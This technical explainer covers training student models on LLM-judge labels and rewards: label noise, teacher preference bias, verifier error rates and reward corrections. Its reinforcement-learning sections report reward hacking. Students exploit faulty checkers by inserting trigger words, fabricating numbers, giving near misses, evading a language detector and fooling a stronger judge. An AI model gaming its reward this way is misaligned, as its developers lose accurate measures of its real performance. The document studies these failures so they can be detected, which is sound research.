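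It isn't clear how much the ensemble's choice of labels helped. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels it replaced, and replacing a third of the labels with gold ones would help however they were chosen. A fairer test would replace the same number of randomly chosen labels with gold ones and compare the students.

Filtering out labels the judge is unsure of may do little to remove systematic errors, because a judge is often confident when it makes them. If it misreads every sentence of a certain type in the same way, its probabilities will favor one label and repeated prompts will give the same answer. These filters are better at finding borderline items, where errors are more likely to be random.

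Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, found something similar when they dropped doubtful labels instead of replacing them. Their judge, GPT-4, labelled each text three times, and about 85% of texts got the same label every time. These consistent labels were considerably more accurate than the rest. But students trained only on them scored 0.004 lower on F1, on average, than students trained on all the labels. Removing the doubtful labels cut the training set from 1,250 texts to just over 1,000, so the loss of data may have offset any gain from more accurate labels.

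### Why other studies find near parity

In the main part of the same study, Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 yes/no labelling tasks from published social science papers. They trained each student on 1,000 texts labelled either by people or by GPT-4, then tested it on 1,000 other texts with human labels. The median F1 gap between students trained on human labels and those trained on GPT-4 labels was 0.039, and Pangakis and Wolken described their performance as comparable.

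Median F1 doesn't show the direction of the errors. BERT students trained on human labels had a median precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.54. Students trained on GPT-4's labels had 0.50 and 0.74, close to GPT-4's own 0.51 and 0.80. They learned to flag too much, as GPT-4 did, but F1 barely changed because the higher recall made up for the lower precision.

The other is the spread. For BERT, the gap was no more than 0.04 in either direction on eight tasks, but at least 0.12 in favour of human labels on four. Agreement with the human labels wouldn't have predicted which tasks these were. GPT-4 agreed with them 88% of the time both when identifying references to political groups and when identifying pro-immigration speeches:

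| Task | GPT-4's agreement | GPT-4's precision and recall | Student's F1, human labels | Student's F1, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to political groups | 88% | 0.30 and 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Pro-immigration speeches | 88% | 0.55 and 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

From these figures, about nine in ten of GPT-4's errors on the first task were false positives, against about four in ten on the second. On the first task the student learned to over-flag, and about four in five of its flags were wrong. The second task was also hard to learn from human labels, so there was less performance to lose by training on GPT-4's labels instead. Pangakis and Wolken report one score per setting without the spread over repeated runs, so small differences on single tasks mean little. One RoBERTa student trained on GPT-4's labels found none of the true cases in its task.

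Both studies used the manifesto data, which allows a rough comparison between a weak judge and a stronger one. Lu and Smith's student lost 19 points of macro-F1 when trained on Qwen2.5 7B's labels. With GPT-4's labels, Pangakis and Wolken's BERT student scored 0.85, 0.79 and 0.61 on sentences about the future, past and present, against 0.85, 0.83 and 0.65 with human labels, an average loss of under 3 points. The studies also differed in other ways, since Pangakis and Wolken trained a separate student for each category and had revised GPT-4's instructions after comparing its labels with people's on 250 texts. But the size of the difference suggests that much of the damage in the preprint came from weak judges.

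The judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. During the revision, Pangakis and Wolken noticed that GPT-4 counted any mention of a foreign country as a reference to immigration, and they told it not to. Lyu and colleagues, whose relevance labels appeared among the audits, report a similar case in financial search. A query asked whether paying extra on a mortgage would allow the borrower to postpone later payments. One document explained why it wouldn't, but the judge marked it irrelevant because it didn't help the borrower carry out the plan. On this task and one other, students trained on data from the first version of the instructions did worse than a general-purpose baseline. Students trained after the revision beat that baseline on both tasks. The revisions also changed how the system wrote its training queries, so the better labels account for only part of the gain.

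More recent judges have done better still. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) trained four encoders, with ten random seeds each, to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers supplied 3,800 training labels, one per comment, and GPT-5.2 labelled 24,774 comments for about a tenth of the cost. The encoders trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set beat those trained on the human labels. The abstract reports the same result for the open model Qwen3.5-122B, but the introduction describes its labels only as matching human ones.

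Those sets differ in size by a factor of 6.5, so the result shows the value of having many cheap labels, not that the two kinds of label are equally good. The human labels were also noisy. The crowdworkers' average kappa with each other was 0.47, while a domain expert's kappa with their majority vote was 0.73. If a single crowdworker's label is wrong 15% of the time at random, 3,800 of them are about as useful as 1,900 clean ones. A judge that makes some systematic errors can do better than that on average simply by labelling more examples.

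A student can still be biased on particular topics. GPT-5.2 performed well only when its prompt asked the same two questions the crowdworkers answered, whether a comment refers to immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. With one overall question, it flagged 30.2% of the comments instead of 21.8%. Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6% even with the two questions. Hakimi and colleagues found that every version except GPT-5.2 with two questions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Those are policy topics, so a student trained on such labels would tend to treat criticism of immigration policy as hostility.

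Even the 21.8% may be too high. The crowd flagged a similar share of the test comments, 21.7%, but the researchers had oversampled comments likely to be hostile, so people would probably have flagged a smaller share of the whole pool.

Strong judges are also weaker at some tasks than others. In *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and language models, GPT-5 scored 78.9% on classification and people scored 79.1%. On reranking, ordering documents by how well they answer a query, people scored 88.3% and the best of nine language models scored 78.0%. A developer can therefore infer little from a judge's near-human classification score about a student that has to rank documents.

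The early plateau doesn't appear in every study either. Lyu and colleagues trained a search model on 10,000 synthetic examples, then doubled the number repeatedly up to 320,000. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose with every doubling, from 30.88 to 33.20. They didn't train a student on human labels at the same sizes, so these results don't show how much better the student would have been without the judge's errors.

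### When the student is itself a judge

Developers also train small models to do the judging, because a large proprietary judge is expensive to run and may change without notice. The small model, or student, learns from pairs of answers, a label marking the better one, and often the large judge's written reasons. If the large judge favours its own style of writing, the student may favour that style too.

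Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this teacher preference bias in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained the open model Mistral-7B on GPT-4's judgments and, for comparison, on GPT-3.5's judgments of the same pairs. Two of the test sets, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, contain ordinary human preferences. In a third, OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in each pair after being told to make it flawed or off-topic, so a low score means the student favors GPT-4's writing.

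| Mistral-7B's training | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5's judgments | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4's judgments | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| AGDe-Judge, with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 71.5% | 59.8% | 39.1% |

The student trained on GPT-4's judgments was the more accurate one on ordinary comparisons, so a developer who checked only the first two columns would have picked it. But it was also the most biased on OffsetBias, where it chose the flawed answer more than four times in five. On MT-Bench pairs with one GPT-4 answer, people preferred that answer 62.8% of the time, while this student preferred it 75.3%.

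Accurate labels weren't enough to prevent the bias. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the two training sets had identical labels and differed only in the written reasons. The student trained on GPT-4's reasons still scored lower on OffsetBias, with 18.0% against 23.0% for the student trained on GPT-3.5's reasons. The researchers' examples suggest that this happened because GPT-4's reasons included praise for features common in its own answers, such as citations and depth, and its student then rewarded vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off the topic.

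Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a second model, the assistant, that doesn't share the judge's preference:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs. The pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4 train a small scoring model, which estimates how much better the winning answer is in every pair. AGDe-Judge drops pairs with a small or negative margin.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's reasons to take them into account.
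3. The student trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten reasons.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the student's OffsetBias score rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and it chose GPT-4's answer on MT-Bench 68.7% of the time, down from 75.3%. Its accuracy rose on five of six standard test sets and fell slightly on the sixth. Each test set had about 1,000 items or fewer, so gains like the one from 70.0% to 71.5% could be due to chance. Cleaning only the labels raised the OffsetBias score to 27.4%, and cleaning only the reasons raised it to 33.5%, so the reasons seem to contain more of the bias.

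The repaired student still chose the flawed answer in 61% of cases. The result depends heavily on the cut-off in the first step. The OffsetBias score was 39.1% at a margin of 5, the researchers' setting, but 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. A developer would need human-labelled pairs to choose the cut-off, and a separate set to measure the result.

The same problem can affect a chatbot tuned on preference labels. If one answer in each pair tends to come from the judge or a closely related model, the chatbot learns to write like the judge, whether or not people prefer that style. Using answers from several unrelated models would reduce this effect.

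### Comparing human and synthetic labels directly

Agreement rates and audits can suggest how a student will turn out, but the most direct evidence comes from training one copy of the student on human labels and another on the judge's labels, then comparing them. In the basic version, people and the judge label the same items, and the two students are otherwise trained and tested the same way.

As in an audit, the people who write the test labels shouldn't see the judge's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4's average F1 on 20 labels was 0.47 against annotators who had worked unaided, and its performance was significantly higher against annotators who had reviewed a language model's suggestions. Testing against these reviewed labels would favour the student trained on synthetic labels.

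The test labels should also be more reliable than the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues used one vote per comment for training and three or six for testing, then had an expert relabel a tenth of the test comments. Both groups of students should use the same human labels for choices such as when to stop training, so that neither group benefits from extra human labels.

Several random seeds are essential because Lu and Smith's students varied so much. With five runs and a standard deviation of 5.3 points, the average accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is larger than many differences a developer would care about.

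Two additions make the results easier to interpret. Training a third student on a second set of human labels for the same items shows how much the outcome depends on who labels them. Training on synthetic sets of several sizes separates the judge's random errors from its systematic ones. If the student's errors on a group of items shrink as the synthetic set grows, the judge's errors there were mostly random, but if they level off above those of the human-trained student, the judge's errors there are probably systematic. It is fair to include the larger synthetic sets in the comparison, because being able to afford them is the main reason to use a judge.

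The developer then has to decide what counts as "no worse". As with the search for error patterns, finding no significant difference isn't enough. It is better to choose a margin before training, such as one percentage point, and accept the synthetic labels only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger loss. One point is about the size of the severe share in the audit by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

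A smaller margin requires a larger test set. Suppose the two students are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 8% of the test items. The developer then needs about 5,000 test items for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. With roughly 1,000, about as many as Hakimi and colleagues had, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is 2.2 points.

The comparison also needs a margin for each group where the audit found a pattern or gave reason to suspect one. A student trained on synthetic labels can have the same overall accuracy as one trained on human labels while being one point better on 90% of items and nine points worse on the other 10%. A three-point margin requires about 550 test items per group, so a developer with a limited budget will have to choose the few groups where a loss would matter most.

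## Using the judge's verdicts as rewards

When a developer trains a student on a fixed set of labels, the judge's errors don't change after the audit. In reinforcement learning, the student writes new answers at every step, and each update makes answers the judge accepts more likely. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the student may write more answers of that kind, so an error that was rare in the audit can become common.

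Suppose we train a student with the earlier judge, which accepts any wrong answer over a thousand words. The student initially gets 60% of its answers right on the easy half of the training questions and none right on the hard half. On each half, 0.5% of its answers are long and wrong. Each round of training doubles the odds that the student writes an answer the judge accepts.

| Round of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | Long wrong answers |
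|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 48.6% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 49.6% | 42.3% |

The judge graded 99.5% of the answers correctly at the audit but only 58% ten rounds later, although the judge hadn't changed. On the easy questions, right answers outnumber long wrong ones by 120 to 1, and training favours both equally, so the ratio stays the same. On the hard questions, only long wrong answers earn a reward, so the student learns to write those. A real student might do worse, because a habit learned on hard questions can spread to easy ones.

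### Random errors and J

A verifier is whatever assigns the reward, either an LLM judge or a program that compares answers or runs tests. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately added errors to exact programs.

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and its errors are random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate, and a right answer earns 1 minus the false negative rate. Both cases fit one formula:

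expected reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lopsided judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, so J is 0.88, and the expected reward is 0.10 for a wrong answer and 0.98 for a right one. The constant 0.10 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its average direction.

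If J is above 0, right answers get higher rewards than wrong ones on average, and the student improves. If J is 0, the average rewards are equal, so the student learns nothing from them. If J is below 0, wrong answers get higher rewards and training makes the student worse. Statisticians call J Youden's index. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high J. The judge in the first section agreed with humans on 90% of answers, but it accepted 95% of the right ones and 83% of the wrong ones, so its J is only 0.11.

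Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast a student improves under GRPO. Let p be the chance that the student answers a question wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

For any J above 0, p falls towards zero, and random errors change only how long that takes. If p is exactly 1, it stays there, because the student never writes a right answer for the verifier to reward.

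The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping test results. They measured the share of new problems the model solved on its first try, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
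| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined the direction. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know whether the students with noisy rewards would have caught up. Developers also stop training at some point, so a model that learns more slowly can end up worse.

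False positives also harm training more than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how their formula behaves late in training, but at that stage the formula predicts faster learning with the verifier that has no false negatives, which did worse. The formula does fit the result early in training. When a student solves 13 problems in 100, the verifier with only false positives rewards all 13 right programs and 61 wrong ones. The one with only false negatives rewards about four programs, all of them right. Its rewards vary less, so σ is smaller, and the formula predicts that the student learns about 2.3 times as fast. This overstates the advantage, because a verifier that rejects almost everything often gives a whole group of answers the same reward, which teaches the student nothing.

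The formula also omits the KL penalty, a common part of training that discourages the student from moving far from its starting model. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the student settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. A lower J then means lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that students can tolerate a lot of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems, grouping 16 answers to each problem. They reversed all of a group's test results with a set probability. If this happens to 30% of groups, the other 70% push the student the right way and the 30% push it the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the signal and matches a J of 0.4.

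When each reward had up to a 20% chance of being reversed, the students' average score on the unit tests stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached with clean rewards. The loss was 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The evidence for a loss under one point is weak, though, because there were only 90 test problems and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they say their results don't cover a judge that misreads the same problem every time.

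### Errors the student can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic errors. They used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check every answer exactly. They built specific errors into the checker and trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

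| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
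| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the student improves more slowly than with a perfect checker but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it improves but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, its accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. The pattern held over three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. The term "delay" understates the harm in one case, where OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random.

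Students can often learn to avoid false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the student has another way to write the answer. If a judge rejects every answer on some topic, the student can't learn anything about that topic.

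When the checker accepted near misses, nearly all of the students' wrong answers soon became near misses, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong. This caused the plateaus, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

The "python" and "Certainly" runs differ because the students learned a different habit along with each word. A student rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. A student rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and its output. It couldn't run code, so it made up the final number, and rewarding the word also rewarded the made-up numbers.

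Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. An answer's true advantage is its true reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. For example, in groups of four with two right answers, each right answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a phrase appears in ten such answers and seven are right, its conditional advantage is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. A positive value means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the rest.

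To see how well this predicts the outcome, they collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers before training. They ran a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. These four examples come from their results:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the student did |
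|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition and still solved the problem |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase while solving the problem |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Ignored the phrase and solved the problem |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the instructions and gave no answer |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with right answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, the student first learned to solve the problem, and the phrase died out.

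The last row shows that a checker with a higher J can give much worse training results. Before training, the checker for "reason step by" accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, so its J was at least about 0.85, yet it ruined its student. The checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of only 0.5, but OLMo3-7B still reached 87.4% with it. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. This lowered the false positive rate at the start but gave worse results, probably because it taught the students to aim too high or too low.

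An error that harms one student can be harmless for another. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so it never found that loophole. But when the checker accepted near misses, this student collapsed at most of the tolerances tried instead of reaching a plateau, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer.

Some errors are also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted every answer whose length fell within a certain range, most students didn't learn to hit that range reliably, and training was only delayed. The long-answer example at the start of this section is therefore close to a worst case. When the "python" loophole worked 80% of the time instead of every time, the students no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting it. This is somewhat reassuring for LLM judges because their errors often vary from one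 answer to the next.

### What happens with real judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with an LLM judge, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. A student rewarded by a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, against 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the student peaked early at 0.704 and then got worse, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the passing programs, but a larger share of the small judge's acceptances were wrong. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one training run with each judge.

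Real verifiers make different kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule checker, which tests whether the final answer equals the reference, with an LLM verifier. On MATH-500, a benchmark of maths problems, the rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. The LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is about 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier.

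Random errors would mostly just slow the student's learning, but an LLM judge's false positives often depend on the wording of the answer, which the student controls. Judges can even be led to accept empty answers, and some students trained on such judges have ended up writing mostly empty answers.

Gupta and Joshi argue in their survey that the type of error explains most of the apparent contradictions. Random errors slow training. Errors the student can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger, such as wrong reference answers, gradually lower accuracy. In one experiment they review, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own typical mistakes. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower when a tenth of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

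In the audit by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the judge made mistakes on verbose answers. These answers are a small problem in a fixed training set, but a student might learn to produce them if the same judge supplied rewards. The effect would depend on the direction of the judge's errors, which the audit doesn't report. The student would probably learn to write more concisely if the judge tended to reject such answers, but it could learn to hedge by offering several answers at once if the judge accepted them.

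There is some direct evidence that a weak judge's errors become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training run in which a judge marked answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the student hadn't really met rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge there was no such trend. They also report an experiment in which judges at most 81% accurate left the student worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, since you can't tell from accuracy which errors a student can exploit.

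The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics, and few of the students had more than 32 billion parameters. Other models may be less tolerant of wrong rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

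A Qwen model's gain on an old maths benchmark also doesn't show that the judge's rewards were any good. In one experiment in the survey, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entirely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Training a second copy of the student on random rewards would show how much of the gain came from the judge.

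### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows the judge's two error rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, the backward correction, replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

This formula is the one used to correct measured accuracy in the section on error patterns, applied here to a single answer. With the LLM verifier's rates, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.336) / 0.502 = 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. GRPO normally standardises each group's rewards, which would undo this rescaling, so Cai and colleagues bypass that step. The correction becomes unstable when J is small. If the judge accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones, J is 0.1, and every accepted answer gets +5 and every rejected one −5.

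The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by that rate and the update for each rejected answer by that rate minus 1. For the rule checker, these weights are 0.104 and −0.896. The checker rejects 10.4% of right answers, so their average weight is 0.896 × 0.104 − 0.104 × 0.896 = 0. Wrong answers have an average weight of −J, so the student learns by moving away from them. This makes right answers more likely because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one.

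Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training with an appeals mechanism, in which a small LLM verifier rechecks a random sample of the answers that the rule checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 450 of 1,000 answers, and the verifier overturns five of 55 sampled rejections. That suggests about 50 of the 550 rejections were wrong, so the false negative rate is about 50 / (450 + 50) = 10%.

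The estimate depends on the accuracy of the appeals verifier. If that verifier were as lenient as the LLM verifier tested on MATH-500, it would overturn about 21 of the 55 rejections instead of five, and the estimated false negative rate would be 32%. Having a person relabel those 55 answers would reveal the error.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer. With real verifiers, it raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction didn't help when the wrong reference answers matched the student's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Neither correction has a published test against errors that the student can exploit, and both will probably fail there because a trick answer that the judge accepts gets the same corrected reward as a right answer.

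### Repeating the audit during training

In the audit before training, the developer should check whether the student could learn to produce the feature that misled the judge in each severe false positive. The student can easily reproduce a phrase, a layout or a habit of giving several answers, but not a rare ambiguity in a question. If the audit includes several labelled answers to each question, the developer can also work out the feature's conditional advantage and how often it appears. A common feature that tends to come with wrong answers is a reason to fix the judge before training.

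This can't replace new human labels, because the student may find errors that weren't in the original sample. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the student's own outputs at the start and end of training. It is safer to check in between as well. In one experiment they review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and students began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps. In the arithmetic experiment with near misses, the checker's false positive rate rose to nearly 100% in about 50 steps.

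The repeat audits can be smaller than the first if they concentrate on answers the judge accepts, since exploitable errors appear there. In the long-answer example, 100 accepted answers would contain about two wrong ones before training, 13 after five rounds and 46 after ten. The annotators should work blind, as in the first audit, and label answers from the current student.

Plotting the judge's reward and the true reward together also helps. In that example, both are still rising after five rounds, and neither curve looks wrong on its own. But the gap between them has grown from half a point to seven points, and it keeps growing after the true reward levels off.

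People and the judge should score the same answers, because this makes the gap between their average scores much easier to measure. With 200 shared answers and a judge that is wrong on 5% of them, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If people and the judge scored separate samples of 200, the standard error would be about 5 points. Where an exact check exists, it can provide the true reward without human labelling.

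A stronger judge is a poor substitute for people when checking models trained on a judge's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi point out that in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, student models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger model used as the gold standard.

Between audits, a developer can track simple features of the student's answers, such as length, opening words and format, without human labels. A sudden jump in one of these is a good reason to audit sooner and sample extra answers with that feature, though it doesn't prove there is a problem, since students also change their style as they improve.

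If the gap keeps widening, training for longer won't help. The developer should return to the last checkpoint from before the gap opened, fix the judge and audit it again. Retraining the judge on the false positives found so far can help but may not be enough. In one study in the survey, retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found answers that fooled the retrained judges up to 31% of the time.

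Another option is to mix in some exact checks. Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for one step in every ten and the faulty one for the rest. Most runs that had plateaued were then only delayed. For the "python" error, the student still collapsed unless every second step used the correct checker. In most cases, the students kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with right answers. The faulty checker therefore kept accepting everything, and the students learned almost entirely from the exact checks.

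## Measuring the student's true performance

The easiest way to test a trained student is to compare its labels with the judge's, because the judge can label as many test items as the developer wants. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this, and every accuracy figure they report for their student is the share of answers on which it agreed with the judge. This share can be higher or lower than the student's true performance, depending on how the student labels the items the judge got wrong.

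### From a synthetic score to a human one

Let r be the agreement rate between the judge and humans, A_S the student's accuracy against the judge's synthetic labels, and A_H its accuracy against human labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose this correction:

A_H = (2r − 1) × A_S + 1 − r

Their student matched the judge on 89.2% of answers to questions about a passage. With r = 97.5%, the formula gives 87.2%.

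With only two possible labels, the student matches the human label if it matches the judge where the judge and the human agree, or differs from the judge where they disagree. The correction assumes that the student matches the judge equally often in both cases, here 89.2% of the time. This may not hold for a student trained on the judge's labels, because it may have learned the judge's mistakes or averaged them out. The researchers write that the assumption fits their observations, but they give no figures.

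The copied-error rate, c, replaces this assumption with a quantity that a developer can measure. For now, count every disagreement with the human label as a judge error. Let m be the share of the remaining items on which the student matches the judge. Then

A_S = r × m + (1 − r) × c

A_H = r × m + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

A_H = A_S + (1 − r)(1 − 2c)

| Copied-error rate | A_H when A_S = 89.2% and r = 97.5% |
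|---|---|
| 100% (the student repeats every judge error) | 86.7% |
| 89.2% (the published assumption) | 87.2% |
| 50% | 89.2% |
| 0% (the student repeats none) | 91.7% |

For an accurate student, the published correction gives an estimate close to the worst case for its true performance. The estimate is at most half a point too high if the student copies more of the judge's errors than the formula assumes, but 4.5 points too low if it copies none.

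The copied-error rate matters more when comparing students. The two judges described earlier were each right 90% of the time, but one made random errors and the other was wrong on a single kind of input. With enough data, the first judge's student answers everything correctly, so it matches its judge only 90% of the time. The second judge's student matches its judge every time but is right only 90% of the time. A developer who relied on the synthetic scores would choose the second student, even though it is less accurate.

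The 87.2% estimate uses the judge's 97.5% rate of agreement with people across all 15 question sets. On the four sets about passages, the rate was 96.8%, which lowers the published formula's estimate to 86.7% and gives a possible range of 86.0% to 92.4%. The formula also treats every human label as correct, although only about half of the disagreements in the audit were judge errors. To estimate true performance, the developer should replace 1 − r, the disagreement rate, with the share of items on which adjudication found the judge wrong. If that share is 1.2%, the student's true accuracy is between 88.0% and 90.4%.

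With more than two labels, the student can differ from the judge and still be wrong. The term (1 − 2c) then becomes (h − c), where h is the share of the judge's errors on which the student gives the right label.

### When the difference is negligible

Since c lies between 0 and 1, a synthetic score can differ from the human one by at most 1 − r. The gap between two students tested on the same items can be off by twice as much, because one student may copy all of the judge's errors while the other copies none:

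error in the gap = 2(1 − r)(c₁ − c₂)

If both students copy the same share of errors, the gap is exactly right.

A developer can ignore the difference when 2(1 − r) is clearly smaller than the gap that matters for the decision. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues mainly wanted to show that their student beats text matching, an older method that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer.

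| Kind of question | Student's match with the judge | Text matching's match with the judge | Gap (points) | Agreement between judge and humans | Largest possible error in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.7% | 88.8% | 8.9 | 96.8% | 6.4 |
| Questions about a passage | 89.2% | 73.0% | 16.2 | 96.8% | 6.4 |
| Maths | 93.9% | 87.3% | 6.6 | 98.7% | 2.6 |

Even in the worst case, the student outperforms text matching on all three kinds of question, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the copied-error rate.

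The comparison with large language models is less certain. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about passages, the student matched the judge on 90.8% of answers and the open model Gemma-3 12B matched it on 89.6%. The judge agreed with people on 96.7%, so the 1.2-point gap could be off by as much as 6.6 points. If the student shared 90% of the judge's errors and Gemma shared 70%, Gemma would be slightly more accurate. The student plausibly shares more of them, since only the student learned from this judge. On SQuAD-v2, another set of questions about passages, the student's lead of 8.2 points over Qwen-3 14B is larger than the possible error of 5.8 points.

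When the student matches the judge almost perfectly, its accuracy must be close to the judge's. On the school science questions of ARC-Easy, people disagreed with the judge on 3.1% of answers, while the student disagreed with it on only 0.3%. The student therefore sided with the judge on at least 90% of the answers that people disputed, even if all its own disagreements were among them. It scored 99.7% against the judge, but its accuracy against human labels is between 96.6% and 97.2%. These figures are rough because the sample probably included only about seven disputed answers from ARC-Easy. Some of the seven may also have been human errors, where the student was right to side with the judge.

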